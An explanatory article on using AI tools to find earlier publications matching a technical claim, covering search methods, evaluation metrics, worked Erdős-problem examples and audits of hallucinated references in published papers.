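# AI literature search: finding earlier work that matches a technical claim, and summarising it accurately

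## What must go right before an AI literature search can be trusted?

AI literature search is the use of a language model to find earlier publications and report their content. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that are trained on text and produce text. Researchers now use them alongside keyword search engines, citation indexes and well-read colleagues. In mathematics, theoretical physics and philosophy, researchers often want to know the history of a specific theorem, model or argument. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a search engine for mathematical statements, gives the typical purposes of such a search as checking whether a result already exists, finding related results and tracing its origin.

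Prior work is anything published earlier that states, implies or closely anticipates the claim, and people regularly overlook it. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 14,000 preprints withdrawn from arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers before journal publication. Authors withdrew 2.5% of these because the results were already in the literature. The true rate of duplication could be quite different, since the count covers only withdrawn papers and only duplication that somebody noticed.

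### One claim and two questions

In 2025, Compton, Lugosi, Mourtada, Qian and Zhivotovskiy proved that every convex, compact set K of points with d non-negative coordinates contains a list of at most 2⁸ᵈ representative points, such that every point θ of K has a representative φ with θⱼ ≤ 32φⱼ in every coordinate j. They call the list a 32-ratio cover. The bound on its length depends only on d.

Researchers with a result like this want an AI tool to tell them whether anyone has done it before and exactly what is in the papers it finds. In August 2025, before the theorem was public, Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave the theorem to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. The exchange appears in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. After eight minutes, GPT-5 equated ratio covers with "approximate Pareto sets", a concept from the study of choices that involve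 trade-offs between several goals, and named a 2000 paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis.

Zhivotovskiy remarks that the reference could at first look like a hallucination, but it was real and relevant. The older proof yields covers with a factor of 1 + ε, much finer than 32, and does not need K to be convex. But when the coordinates lie between 1/R and R, its list has on the order of (log R / ε)^(d−1) points, so it grows with R, unlike the 2025 list.

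The older paper had already done part of this, and how much depends on its exact hypotheses. A summary such as "every such set has a small ratio cover" would have pointed to the right source but could still have persuaded the authors to drop a new theorem. This error is called overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding more broadly than the source does. Once they had the hypotheses right, the authors used the connection to sharpen their own result. They obtained covers with a factor of 1 + ε for convex K, again with a size that does not depend on R.

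### Memory, retrieval and agents

A language model can answer such a question from memory, using only what training stored in its parameters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks: this knowledge is frozen when training ends, it may be incomplete or wrong, and the model cannot point to the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right.

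A case reported by Bubeck and colleagues shows how that last drawback can mislead experts. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks an error-correcting code needs if it must avoid a certain family of patterns, the cliques of a graph with n vertices. After several faulty arguments, GPT-5 produced a correct proof that the number is at least n/2, rounded down. The two researchers found a matching construction themselves and thought they had settled an open question. They then learned that a short paper by Alon, on arXiv for nearly three years, contained the same bound and the same proof. GPT-5 seems to have reproduced the proof without its source. GPT-5 Pro found the paper when given a fresh query.

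Retrieval means fetching documents from an index or the web and giving their text to the model to use in writing its answer. Some apparent tests of retrieval actually test the model's memory. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, point to a 2024 experiment by Chelli and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT and Bard to reproduce the reference lists of medical reviews. Neither program queried a database, so the scores measure how far the output overlapped with a real list, not how well the programs can search.

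A simple retrieval system searches, reads and answers in steps its designer fixed in advance. Tang and colleagues describe an agent as a system in which the model chooses, while it runs, whether to search, what to search for and how often. A deep research agent is a language model that runs many searches by itself, reads pages and writes a report with citations. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide its work into planning queries, acquiring evidence, managing a working memory and writing the answer. According to *AgentIR* (2026), such agents often go through more than 20 rounds of retrieval on one task.

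The extra rounds of searching seem to help. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that their agent PaperQA2 answered questions about biology papers significantly more accurately than a version that followed a hard-coded sequence of steps. They attribute this to the agent's ability to change its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers a search had found. They used 2024 models, and the best runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question. An agent that chooses its own steps may also decide not to search at all, and Tang and colleagues warn that models are bad at judging the limits of their own knowledge.

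### Four conditions

Whichever way a tool works, its answer deserves trust only if four things hold.

1. The paper exists, and the reference identifies it correctly.
2. The paper matches the claim.
3. The summary is faithful to the paper.
4. The search missed nothing important.

A reference can fail the existence condition through fabrication (no such paper exists) or metadata mismatch (a real paper is cited with the wrong title, author, year, journal or link). Anyone can catch most of these errors in a minute by looking the paper up. Checking that the paper matches the claim and that the summary is accurate takes a reader who knows the field and has the paper open. Finding a matching paper and summarising it are also separate abilities, so a tool may do one well and the other badly.

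Completeness is the hardest condition to check, because nobody has a full list of what a search should have found. It matters most for a null search, one that reports no earlier work matching the claim. Checking for completeness can be laborious, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent, on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The longest and hardest step was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. The team's count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine at one point to five by the end, because of what they found in sorting out the literature, not because of mathematical errors. Even then, they called their classification an upper bound on novelty.

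### What counts as a match

An earlier paper can match a claim in several ways. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a novelty checker for theorems in which a language model labels each candidate as equivalent, a generalization, a specialization or different. Those labels are a good start, but they don't show when a paper shares a method with the claim or has the same idea in other words.

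An identical match settles whether earlier work covers a claim. Aletheia found a counterexample that resolved Erdős problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a second system, later did the same. The problem turned out to be nearly the same as one from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) treats the two as one problem, while Feng and colleagues speak of a variant.

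A more general result can also settle the question, but someone has to draw the inference. Erdős problem 515 takes an entire function f (one differentiable everywhere in the complex plane) that is not a polynomial, and asks for a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. GPT-5 found a 1984 paper on integrals of e^(−F), where F is any subharmonic function, roughly one whose value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. Setting F = λ log|f| gives the integral in the problem. But log|f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the inference works only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. Bubeck and colleagues had to read the paper closely to confirm that it does.

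If earlier work proves only a special case of a claim, the broader claim is still new, but its author learns which part was already known. For example, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents a proof that every infinite-dimensional complex normed space contains an infinite sequence of unit vectors that are at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε > 0, even after they are rotated by complex numbers of modulus one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated the proof, which was then checked by hand. Earlier papers had proved the result only for spaces with extra geometric properties.

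The proof of a new theorem sometimes reuses an earlier argument. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to Erdős problems 401, 728 and 729 appear to draw on earlier work by Pomerance. A search for the theorem's statement alone would miss this kind of overlap, but the author would still need to credit the earlier work.

Zhivotovskiy ran into the same idea in different vocabulary with ratio covers and Pareto sets. Vocabulary can also differ in any of the other relations. For example, the 1984 paper behind problem 515 is more general than the problem and mentions neither Erdős nor his question.

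None of these boundaries is sharp. For a partial result on problem 750, Erdős wanted every m-vertex piece of a certain graph to contain nearly m/2 vertices with no edges between them. A 1982 paper proves a slightly different result, that each piece contains a bipartite subgraph (one that splits into two sides with no edges inside either) on (1 − ε)m vertices. The larger side of that subgraph is the set Erdős wanted, a step GPT-5 supplied during its search. A researcher about to announce the result would surely count the paper as a match.

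In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by grading overlap on a five-point scale: unrelated, shared topic only, partial coverage with important details differing, strong coverage with minor details missing, and full coverage. They reasonably grade each claim separately, because even highly novel papers are rarely new in every contribution.

### Measuring a search

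The standard measures are simple ratios, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose eight papers in the literature are relevant to a claim, and a tool returns ten papers, including six of those eight.

Recall is the share of the relevant papers that the search finds, and precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant. If a search returns ten papers, including six of the eight relevant ones, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Returning a hundred papers would probably raise recall but greatly lower precision. Recall matters more to someone checking novelty, because an irrelevant paper wastes ten minutes, while a missed one can contain the theorem they believe is new. Testers rarely know every relevant paper, so many tests use questions with a single known answer.

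Hit@k suits those tests. It is the share of queries for which the right item is among the first k results:

Hit@k = (queries with the right item at rank k or better) / (all queries)

Suppose a tester submits five claims. The search returns the right paper at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 9 for the first four, and doesn't return it for the fifth. Then Hit@1 is 1/5 (20%), Hit@5 is 3/5 (60%) and Hit@10 is 4/5 (80%). The scores also depend on what the tester accepts as the right item. When a model names the correct paper but the wrong theorem number, Alexander and colleagues count a hit at the paper level and a miss at the theorem level.

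Citation support is the share of cited statements in the tool's report that their sources bear out. Suppose a report makes 20 statements and cites a source for 16 of them, and a checker finds that the source supports the statement in 12 of those 16 cases. Citation support is then 12/16, or 75%. This ratio leaves out the four uncited statements, so a tool could raise its score by citing sources only for statements that are easy to support. Skarlinski and colleagues guard against this by counting uncited statements separately.

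"Precision" can also mean the share of correct answers among the questions the system chose to answer. PaperQA2 scored 85.2% by that measure and 66.0% over all questions, because it declined to answer about a fifth of them. Interpreting any published percentage requires knowing its denominator.

### How errors multiply

A useful answer has to get through every step. The rates below are invented.

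| Step | Success rate | Right so far |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the relevant paper | 80% | 80% |
| The reference identifies it correctly | 95% | 76% |
| The tool recognises the match | 85% | 65% |
| The summary is faithful | 80% | 52% |

No single rate looks alarming, but nearly half the answers go wrong at some step, even when only one earlier paper matters. If three papers matter and each independently has a 52% chance of being handled correctly, all three will be handled correctly only 14% of the time.

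Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, but they may not be. If the four rates come from four separate tests, we can infer only that between 40% and 80% of answers are right at every step. The figure is 40% if no two failures fall on the same case (20 + 5 + 15 + 20 = 60% of cases fail), and 80% if every other failure falls on a case that the search had already missed.

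Some overlap between failures seems likely, because a case that is hard at one step tends to be hard at the others. The answer to Erdős problem 1043 appears in a side comment between two theorems of a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. This makes the answer hard to find, recognise and summarise. GPT-5 managed it, but a weaker tool would probably fail at several steps at once. Such overlap makes the true chance of getting every step right higher than the product of the separate success rates.

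Giving the model more passages to read makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also adds distraction. Skarlinski and colleagues expected more passages to raise accuracy over all questions and lower precision on the answered ones. In their runs, precision was instead best with fifteen passages and accuracy was best with five, so guessing the size of such effects would be rash.

The cleaner approach is to follow the same questions through every step. Skarlinski and colleagues did this for the half of the task that involves finding papers. They recorded how often the right paper appeared in the search results, remained after ranking, remained after passage selection, and was cited in the final answer. Each rate then applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so one can multiply the rates without assuming that the steps are independent.

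## How does a tool turn a technical claim into a search?

Most tools follow similar steps. They reduce the claim to a few short queries, look these up in an index, merge and rank the results, follow citations, and then read the best candidates and compare them with the claim. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, January 2026) includes the prompts and filtering rules of one such tool, so how it works is easy to follow. The tool takes a whole paper, picks out what its authors present as new, and looks for earlier papers that challenge those claims. Its designers built it to help peer reviewers and ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

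A mathematical claim is a harder case. Take a monic polynomial f, one whose leading coefficient is 1, and the set of points z in the complex plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1. In Erdős problem 1043, posed in 1958, Erdős, Herzog and Piranian asked whether there is always a straight line on which this set casts a shadow of total length at most 2. Suppose a researcher has found a polynomial whose set casts a shadow longer than 2 in every direction, and wants to know whether anyone found one earlier. Pommerenke did, in a 1961 article, according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1043*, an entry in a library of formally stated conjectures. The sample queries below are made up, but the papers are real.

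### From the claim to several queries

OpenNovelty first gives the text of the paper to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. The model writes the paper's core task as one phrase of 5 to 15 words and extracts up to three contributions. For each contribution, it copies at most 40 words from the paper and adds a short paraphrase. It then writes three queries, one main query and two variants, for the core task and for each contribution, which makes 6 to 12 queries per paper.

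Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a paper about AgentGym-RL, a framework for training language-model agents by trial and error. The queries describe the framework in general terms and leave out its name, which earlier papers are very unlikely to contain. The variants replace "multi-turn" with "multi-step" and "reinforcement learning" with "RL".

These are close paraphrases by design, because the team tells the model not to broaden or narrow a query. That keeps the results on topic, but earlier work that matches a claim is often more general or more specific than the claim. The designers of *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for paper search, used a wider range of rewrites. For the polynomial claim, their five kinds could look like this:

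| Rewrite | Sample query |
|---|---|
| Task | shortest projection of the set where a monic polynomial has modulus at most 1 |
| Method | approximating a plane set by polynomial lemniscates |
| Other terminology | width of lemniscate domains |
| Broader | projections of plane sets of capacity 1 |
| Narrower | projections of star-shaped lemniscate domains |

Pommerenke's answer used the ideas of lemniscates and capacity, but neither word appears in the original question. A lemniscate here is a curve on which |f(z)| is constant, and capacity is a measure of a set's size that equals 1 for every shaded set in the problem.

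### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight, so "lemniscate" counts for much more than "polynomial".

Embedding search compares meanings. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

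cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ) / (|q| |d|)

Here m is the number of entries in each list, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + … + qₘ². If q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means the texts are close. If d = (−4, 3), the cosine is 0. Real embeddings often have a thousand entries or more.

Comparing embeddings is fast because a document's embedding doesn't depend on the query. A search engine can compute millions of them in advance, and each new query then needs only one more embedding and a lot of simple multiplication. But the comparison is also coarse, because the model has to reduce each paper to one list of numbers before it sees the query, and one remark in a long article barely affects that list. Adamidi and colleagues describe SemRank, which tries to address this by having a language model extract specific concepts from each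 paper and from the query, and matching those.

Some of the coarseness is unavoidable, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved. Suppose an index holds n documents, and for every possible group of k documents there must be some query that ranks exactly that group on top, with cosines at least 2γ above all the others. Then the number of such groups, C(n, k), can be at most

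(1 + 1/γ)ᵐ

This limit exists because queries for two different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in m dimensions. With ten million documents, groups of 100 and γ = 0.1, embeddings need at least 521 entries, and Weller and colleagues expect real models to need several times the minimum. For a single matching paper (k = 1), the minimum is only 7. So the limit matters for broad requests with many right answers, but the squeezing is a bigger problem for someone looking for one earlier proof.

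Weller and colleagues also compared the two kinds of search on 46 short texts about what invented people like, using 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". BM25 did far better than the embedding models. When the team replaced the words for the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and one leading embedding model's score fell by 39%.

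The phrasing of the queries matters too. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, gave DR Tulu, an open-source deep research agent, three search tools over collections of up to 50,000 papers. On questions with one right paper, the agent found it 81.2% of the time with BM25, and 63.0% and 49.3% of the time with two embedding models. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to DR Tulu's tendency to write queries as strings of keywords. On open-ended questions, the better embedding model was slightly ahead of BM25. The questions with one right paper were rather artificial. They included clues such as the number of authors or the length of the title, so the gap might be smaller for a mathematical claim.

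### Merging and reranking

Running several queries through two kinds of search produces many lists of papers, with raw scores on different scales. *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, October 2026), a prototype similar in outline to OpenNovelty, merges the lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only the ranks. A paper at rank r on a list receives 1/(60 + r) points from that list. A paper ranked 20th by both BM25 and the embedding model gets 2/80 = 0.025 points, while one ranked first by the embedding model and missing from the BM25 list gets 1/61 ≈ 0.016. Favouring papers that both searches find filters out chance matches, but it also penalises a matching paper whose vocabulary differs from the claim's, because only the embedding model can detect it.

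A reranker then reorders the top of the merged list. It processes the query and a candidate together, so it can check whether a particular condition in the claim also appears in the candidate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 texts and 1,000 questions of Weller and colleagues together, answered every question correctly. On the same test, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the right texts in its top two results.

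This method is slower because the model can't read anything until the query arrives. If one reading took a second, ten million papers would take 116 days, while a hundred would take less than two minutes. Tools therefore use the fast method to narrow millions of papers to hundreds, then use the slow one on those that remain.

A reranker that reads both texts can do worse than plain embeddings. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested how well different methods recovered the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. One reranker, a language model that argued for and against each candidate before scoring it, placed 12.2% of the references in its top 100 results, compared with 22.2% for plain embeddings. Reference lists are an imperfect measure, though, because a separate model judged only 51% of the papers' own citations to be at least moderately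 relevant.

OpenNovelty leaves the search and most of the sifting to WisPaper, an academic search engine. Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WisPaper*, explain that it turns each query into a checklist and has a model judge whether a candidate meets each item. OpenNovelty keeps only the papers that meet every item, removes duplicates and cuts the list to a fixed length. For the AgentGym-RL paper, the numbers fell as follows:

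| Stage | Core task (3 queries) | Contributions (9 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers returned | 774 | 1,554 |
| Papers that meet every item | 210 | 336 |
| Papers kept at the end | 50 | 30 |

Seven papers were on both final lists, which left 73. NoveltyScope, by contrast, searches a fixed local collection, which held 1,167 papers when Tian and Liang inspected it.

### Following citations

Citations can lead to papers that a tool's queries miss. Suppose the search for the polynomial claim finds only the 1958 paper that posed the question. Pommerenke's 1961 article cites that paper, and it also cites his 1959 article in German. A tool that follows citations in both directions, as *ScholarQuest* did, could find both articles without searching for "lemniscate".

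Sahu and colleagues found that keyword queries to academic databases never recovered more than about 15% of the papers on the reference lists they tested. Adding the references of the papers found, then the references of those, raised this above 80%, but produced lists of up to 10,000 candidates that still had to be ranked. The test probably overstates how well this method finds overlooked prior work, because papers on the same reference list tend to cite each other, whereas prior work is often overlooked because nobody in the field cites it.

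Following citations can also be slow for people. Bubeck and colleagues mention Erdős problem 339, which comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations. GPT-5 Pro found the published solution on the first attempt when given a screenshot of the problem's web page. OpenNovelty does not follow citations.

### Comparing the candidates with the claim

OpenNovelty compares each contribution with up to ten candidates. The model receives the full text of the new paper and of one candidate at a time, and labels the candidate as "can refute" or "cannot refute" the claim to novelty, or as unclear. The label "can refute" requires word-for-word quotations from both papers. A program then searches the two texts for the quotations, allowing for small differences, and changes the label to "cannot refute" if it doesn't find them. Partial overlap is also labelled "cannot refute", with a note, so a paper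 that proves an important special case gets the same label as one that only shares the topic.

The program can check that a quotation is genuine, but not that the quoted passage covers the claim. In the polynomial example, Pommerenke writes b for the length of the shortest shadow and reports "a lemniscate domain with b > 2.386". To recognise the match, the model must work out that a lemniscate domain is the shaded set of the problem, and that a shortest shadow above 2.386 means every shadow is longer than 2. The old result is therefore stronger than the new claim. Pommerenke's next theorem shows that there is always a direction in which the shadow is shorter than 3.30, so the researcher would also learn an upper limit on the shortest shadow.

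NoveltyScope adds a scoring stage in which a model plays four roles, none of which can trigger another search. A Prosecutor argues that the paper is not new, a Defender argues that it is, a Judge gives a score from 1 to 5, and a Critic can send the score back once.

### The agent's search loop

OpenNovelty writes all its queries before it gets any results. A deep research agent works in a loop instead. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that reasons at each step, then either sends a query or gives its final answer, and can use everything found so far in the next step. An agent could start with "projection of polynomial level sets", find the word "lemniscate" in the results, and use it in the next query.

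Simpler systems can also search in a loop. Adamidi and colleagues describe LITERAS, a medical search tool in which one agent reopens the search if too few articles pass the quality check.

More searching doesn't by itself give better results. On the questions with one right paper, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5 named the right paper 71.7% of the time with an average of about 9 web searches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 38.0% of the time with about 16. They think the stronger models break a question down more accurately and so need fewer searches.

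### Where a true match gets lost

If the tool misstates the claim, the search can miss a matching paper. OpenNovelty's instructions define a contribution as something like a new method, dataset or theoretical formalism. They don't mention theorems, and they exclude purely numerical results, so the tool might leave out a bound such as 2.386. Zhang and colleagues also warn that software often garbles equations when it extracts text from a PDF, and that the tool can't tell whether two formulas are equivalent.

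A matching paper can be hard to find when it uses different vocabulary, as with the 1984 paper that settles Erdős problem 515. The most distinctive part of that problem is an integral, which is hard to type into a search box. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that makes the connection explicit on page 27.

A result buried in a lemma or a remark is even harder to find. Pommerenke's 1961 article "On metric properties of complex polynomials" includes a side comment on problem 1043, but neither the title nor the article's review in MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical reviews, mentions it. WisPaper judges candidates on evidence such as the title and abstract. If this evidence doesn't show that a paper meets an item, OpenNovelty drops the paper before comparing any full text. NoveltyScope indexes only titles and abstracts, and the scoring model in *PaperScout*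 (2026), another search agent, uses nothing else. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a tool that reads full texts because abstracts often omit key technical details, but the tool's first filter also uses only titles and abstracts. Search engines that index every theorem separately avoid part of this problem, but they could also miss a side comment.

Paywalls have a similar effect, since OpenNovelty falls back on the abstract when it has no full text. Hu and colleagues used only open-access papers in their collections, so their BM25 and embedding scores don't reflect this difficulty. Sometimes a website blocks the search itself. When a verification page blocked a query to the ACM Digital Library, a large computer science archive, the search log in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) rightly listed incomplete access instead of zero hits.

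A tool can't find a work that is missing from its index, however good the query is. Zhang and colleagues list very recent preprints, papers in languages other than English and specialised repositories as likely gaps, and Pommerenke's 1959 article could well fall into one of these. Even when papers are in the index, a tool can miss many of them. Ju and colleagues tested WisPaper on TaxoBench, a set of research topics with lists of papers that experts consider essential, and it found 22.26% of the listed papers.

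Finally, the search may stop too early. OpenNovelty reads at most the ten best candidates for each contribution. On open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its searches from about 16 to 6.5, which Hu and colleagues suggest may be a sign of stopping early, while GPT-5 went from about 9 to 14 and got the best results. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) notes that people also stop when the results feel "good enough". The usual formal rule for systematic reviews is to continue until the search has probably found a set share of the relevant papers, such as 70%. But if only one earlier paper contains the theorem, the share found is either 0% or 100%, and a search that has found nothing gives no sign of which papers are still missing.

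## Do the papers exist, and are their details correct?

An AI search tool can name a paper that nobody wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout each gave a different title, university and year. All three titles would suit a machine learning researcher, but none was correct, and no model gave the right year, 2001.

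### Why a model invents references

Developers first train a model to produce text like the documents in a huge collection. The model learns regular patterns, such as spelling, very well. But nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn it only from a document that states it. The same is true of an article's volume and page numbers.

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on the errors that result. Suppose the training text answers many questions that each have one arbitrary right answer, like a birthday. Let s be the number of questions it answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Then, apart from corrections that are small when there are many examples and many possible wrong answers,

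error rate ≥ s

If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This is because when many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The limit assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which is usually true after this first stage of training.

Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong, because it appears so often in training data. A little-cited article from 1961 may appear only a handful of times, and overlooked prior work is often of this kind. The model has still learned what references look like, who works on which topics and which journals publish them, so it can assemble a convincing but false reference. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a check of 50 surveys of language-model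 research, describes fabricated references that recombine real bibliographic elements into publications that don't exist.

A model could simply answer "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model that is 10% sure of a reference earns 0.1 points on average by naming it and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, its average score is then

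p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the 10% guess scores −8 on average.

### Old fabrication rates and current guessing

Early tests asked models for references and counted how many were real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects several of the results. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. In Chelli and colleagues' experiment on medical reviews, the rate ranged from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Bard. Those models are obsolete and answered from memory, so we can infer little from their rates about current tools that search.

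In a later test, GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field. This bias is bad for a novelty check because researchers probably already know the famous papers.

The nearest figures for current models cover factual questions in general, and measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), an article by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

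The test covers a broad range of topics rather than citations, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's references are fake. The rate also leaves out every question the model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right, so its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, which makes about 5% of all questions. The figures do show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

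### What changes when the tool can search

Retrieval removes the main reason a model invents titles, because it can copy them from a page. But the page may not give every detail the reference needs. A preprint may not name a journal, a search result may show only the first author, and the published version may have a different year. If the model fills the gaps from memory, the typical error becomes a metadata mismatch, where the paper is real but the reference gives a wrong author, year or link.

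*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a September check of papers on computing education, describes a reference whose title and venue belong to a real publication but whose listed authors are all wrong. They are prominent people in the field who had nothing to do with the paper. The check doesn't show whether the tool that produced the reference had searched. This kind of error does less harm than an invented paper, since a reader can still find the work by its title. But someone who looks it up by author may decide that it doesn't exist, or credit the wrong people with a theorem.

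Search doesn't rule out invented papers either. The model may not search, or may find nothing and invent a reference anyway. It can also copy an invented reference from an existing reference list. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication, though other papers already cite them.

### Why a working link proves little

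A DOI is a permanent identifier that leads to a publication's page online. If a DOI or link works, a page exists at that address, but the reference is correct only if it describes the publication on that page.

Pommerenke published two articles on the polynomial problem, one in 1959 and one in 1961. If a tool cites the 1961 article but links to the 1959 one, the link will work and lead to the right author and subject, but the reader won't find the side comment that answers Erdős's question.

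Early models were bad at giving accurate references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites 2024 results in which only 16–20% of the references to real papers had the correct DOI. In another early result, 18% of fabricated references came with a link, compared with 5% of real ones, so references with links were, if anything, more likely to be fabricated. A dead link doesn't prove that a paper is fabricated, because the model may have invented only the link. The safe check is to open the page and compare its title, authors, journal and year with the reference.

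### Invented references in finished papers

Tests of models don't measure how many invented references reach finished papers, because authors may catch them first. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities) and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

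The team checked only titles. They searched two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then filtered out entries that were unlikely to be academic references, and the team re-extracted titles that its software had misread. That left 1.54% without a match, and a Google Scholar lookup resolved some of those.

A reference without a match could still be real, since some works are missing from every database. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. These are their estimates for August 2025:

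| Collection | Papers in the audit | Hallucinated share of references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues compared seven fields and found markedly higher rates in social science and computer science than in the rest. The seven included mathematics and physics but not philosophy. The method suits mathematics and physics less well because it can fail to match real references in heavily mathematical papers and has limited coverage of fields whose references leave out titles, as many physics references do. It also can't detect wrong metadata if the title is real, so it would have passed the computing-education reference with the wrong authors.

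The share of references that were hallucinated began to rise in 2023, rose fastest from mid-2024 and had not levelled off when the data ended. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the late surge may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents, which produce citations automatically from web pages. But the rise doesn't show that the tools got worse, because the share in finished papers also depends on how many authors use AI and how carefully they check its output.

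Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A mostly correct reference list therefore doesn't guarantee that any single entry is correct, and neither does journal publication. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

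The rise in fabricated references is much more certain than their overall rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues, which found 4,046 fabricated references among 125.6 million in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. That is about 1 in 31,000, whereas the audit's estimate for PubMed Central is about 1 in 370. The different periods explain only a small part of the gap, because the share of affected papers in the Lancet study was only about twice as high in 2025 as over the whole period. The audit may have counted real works that the databases had not yet indexed, and the Lancet study may have missed many fabrications. Both found a steep rise, though. In the Lancet study, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

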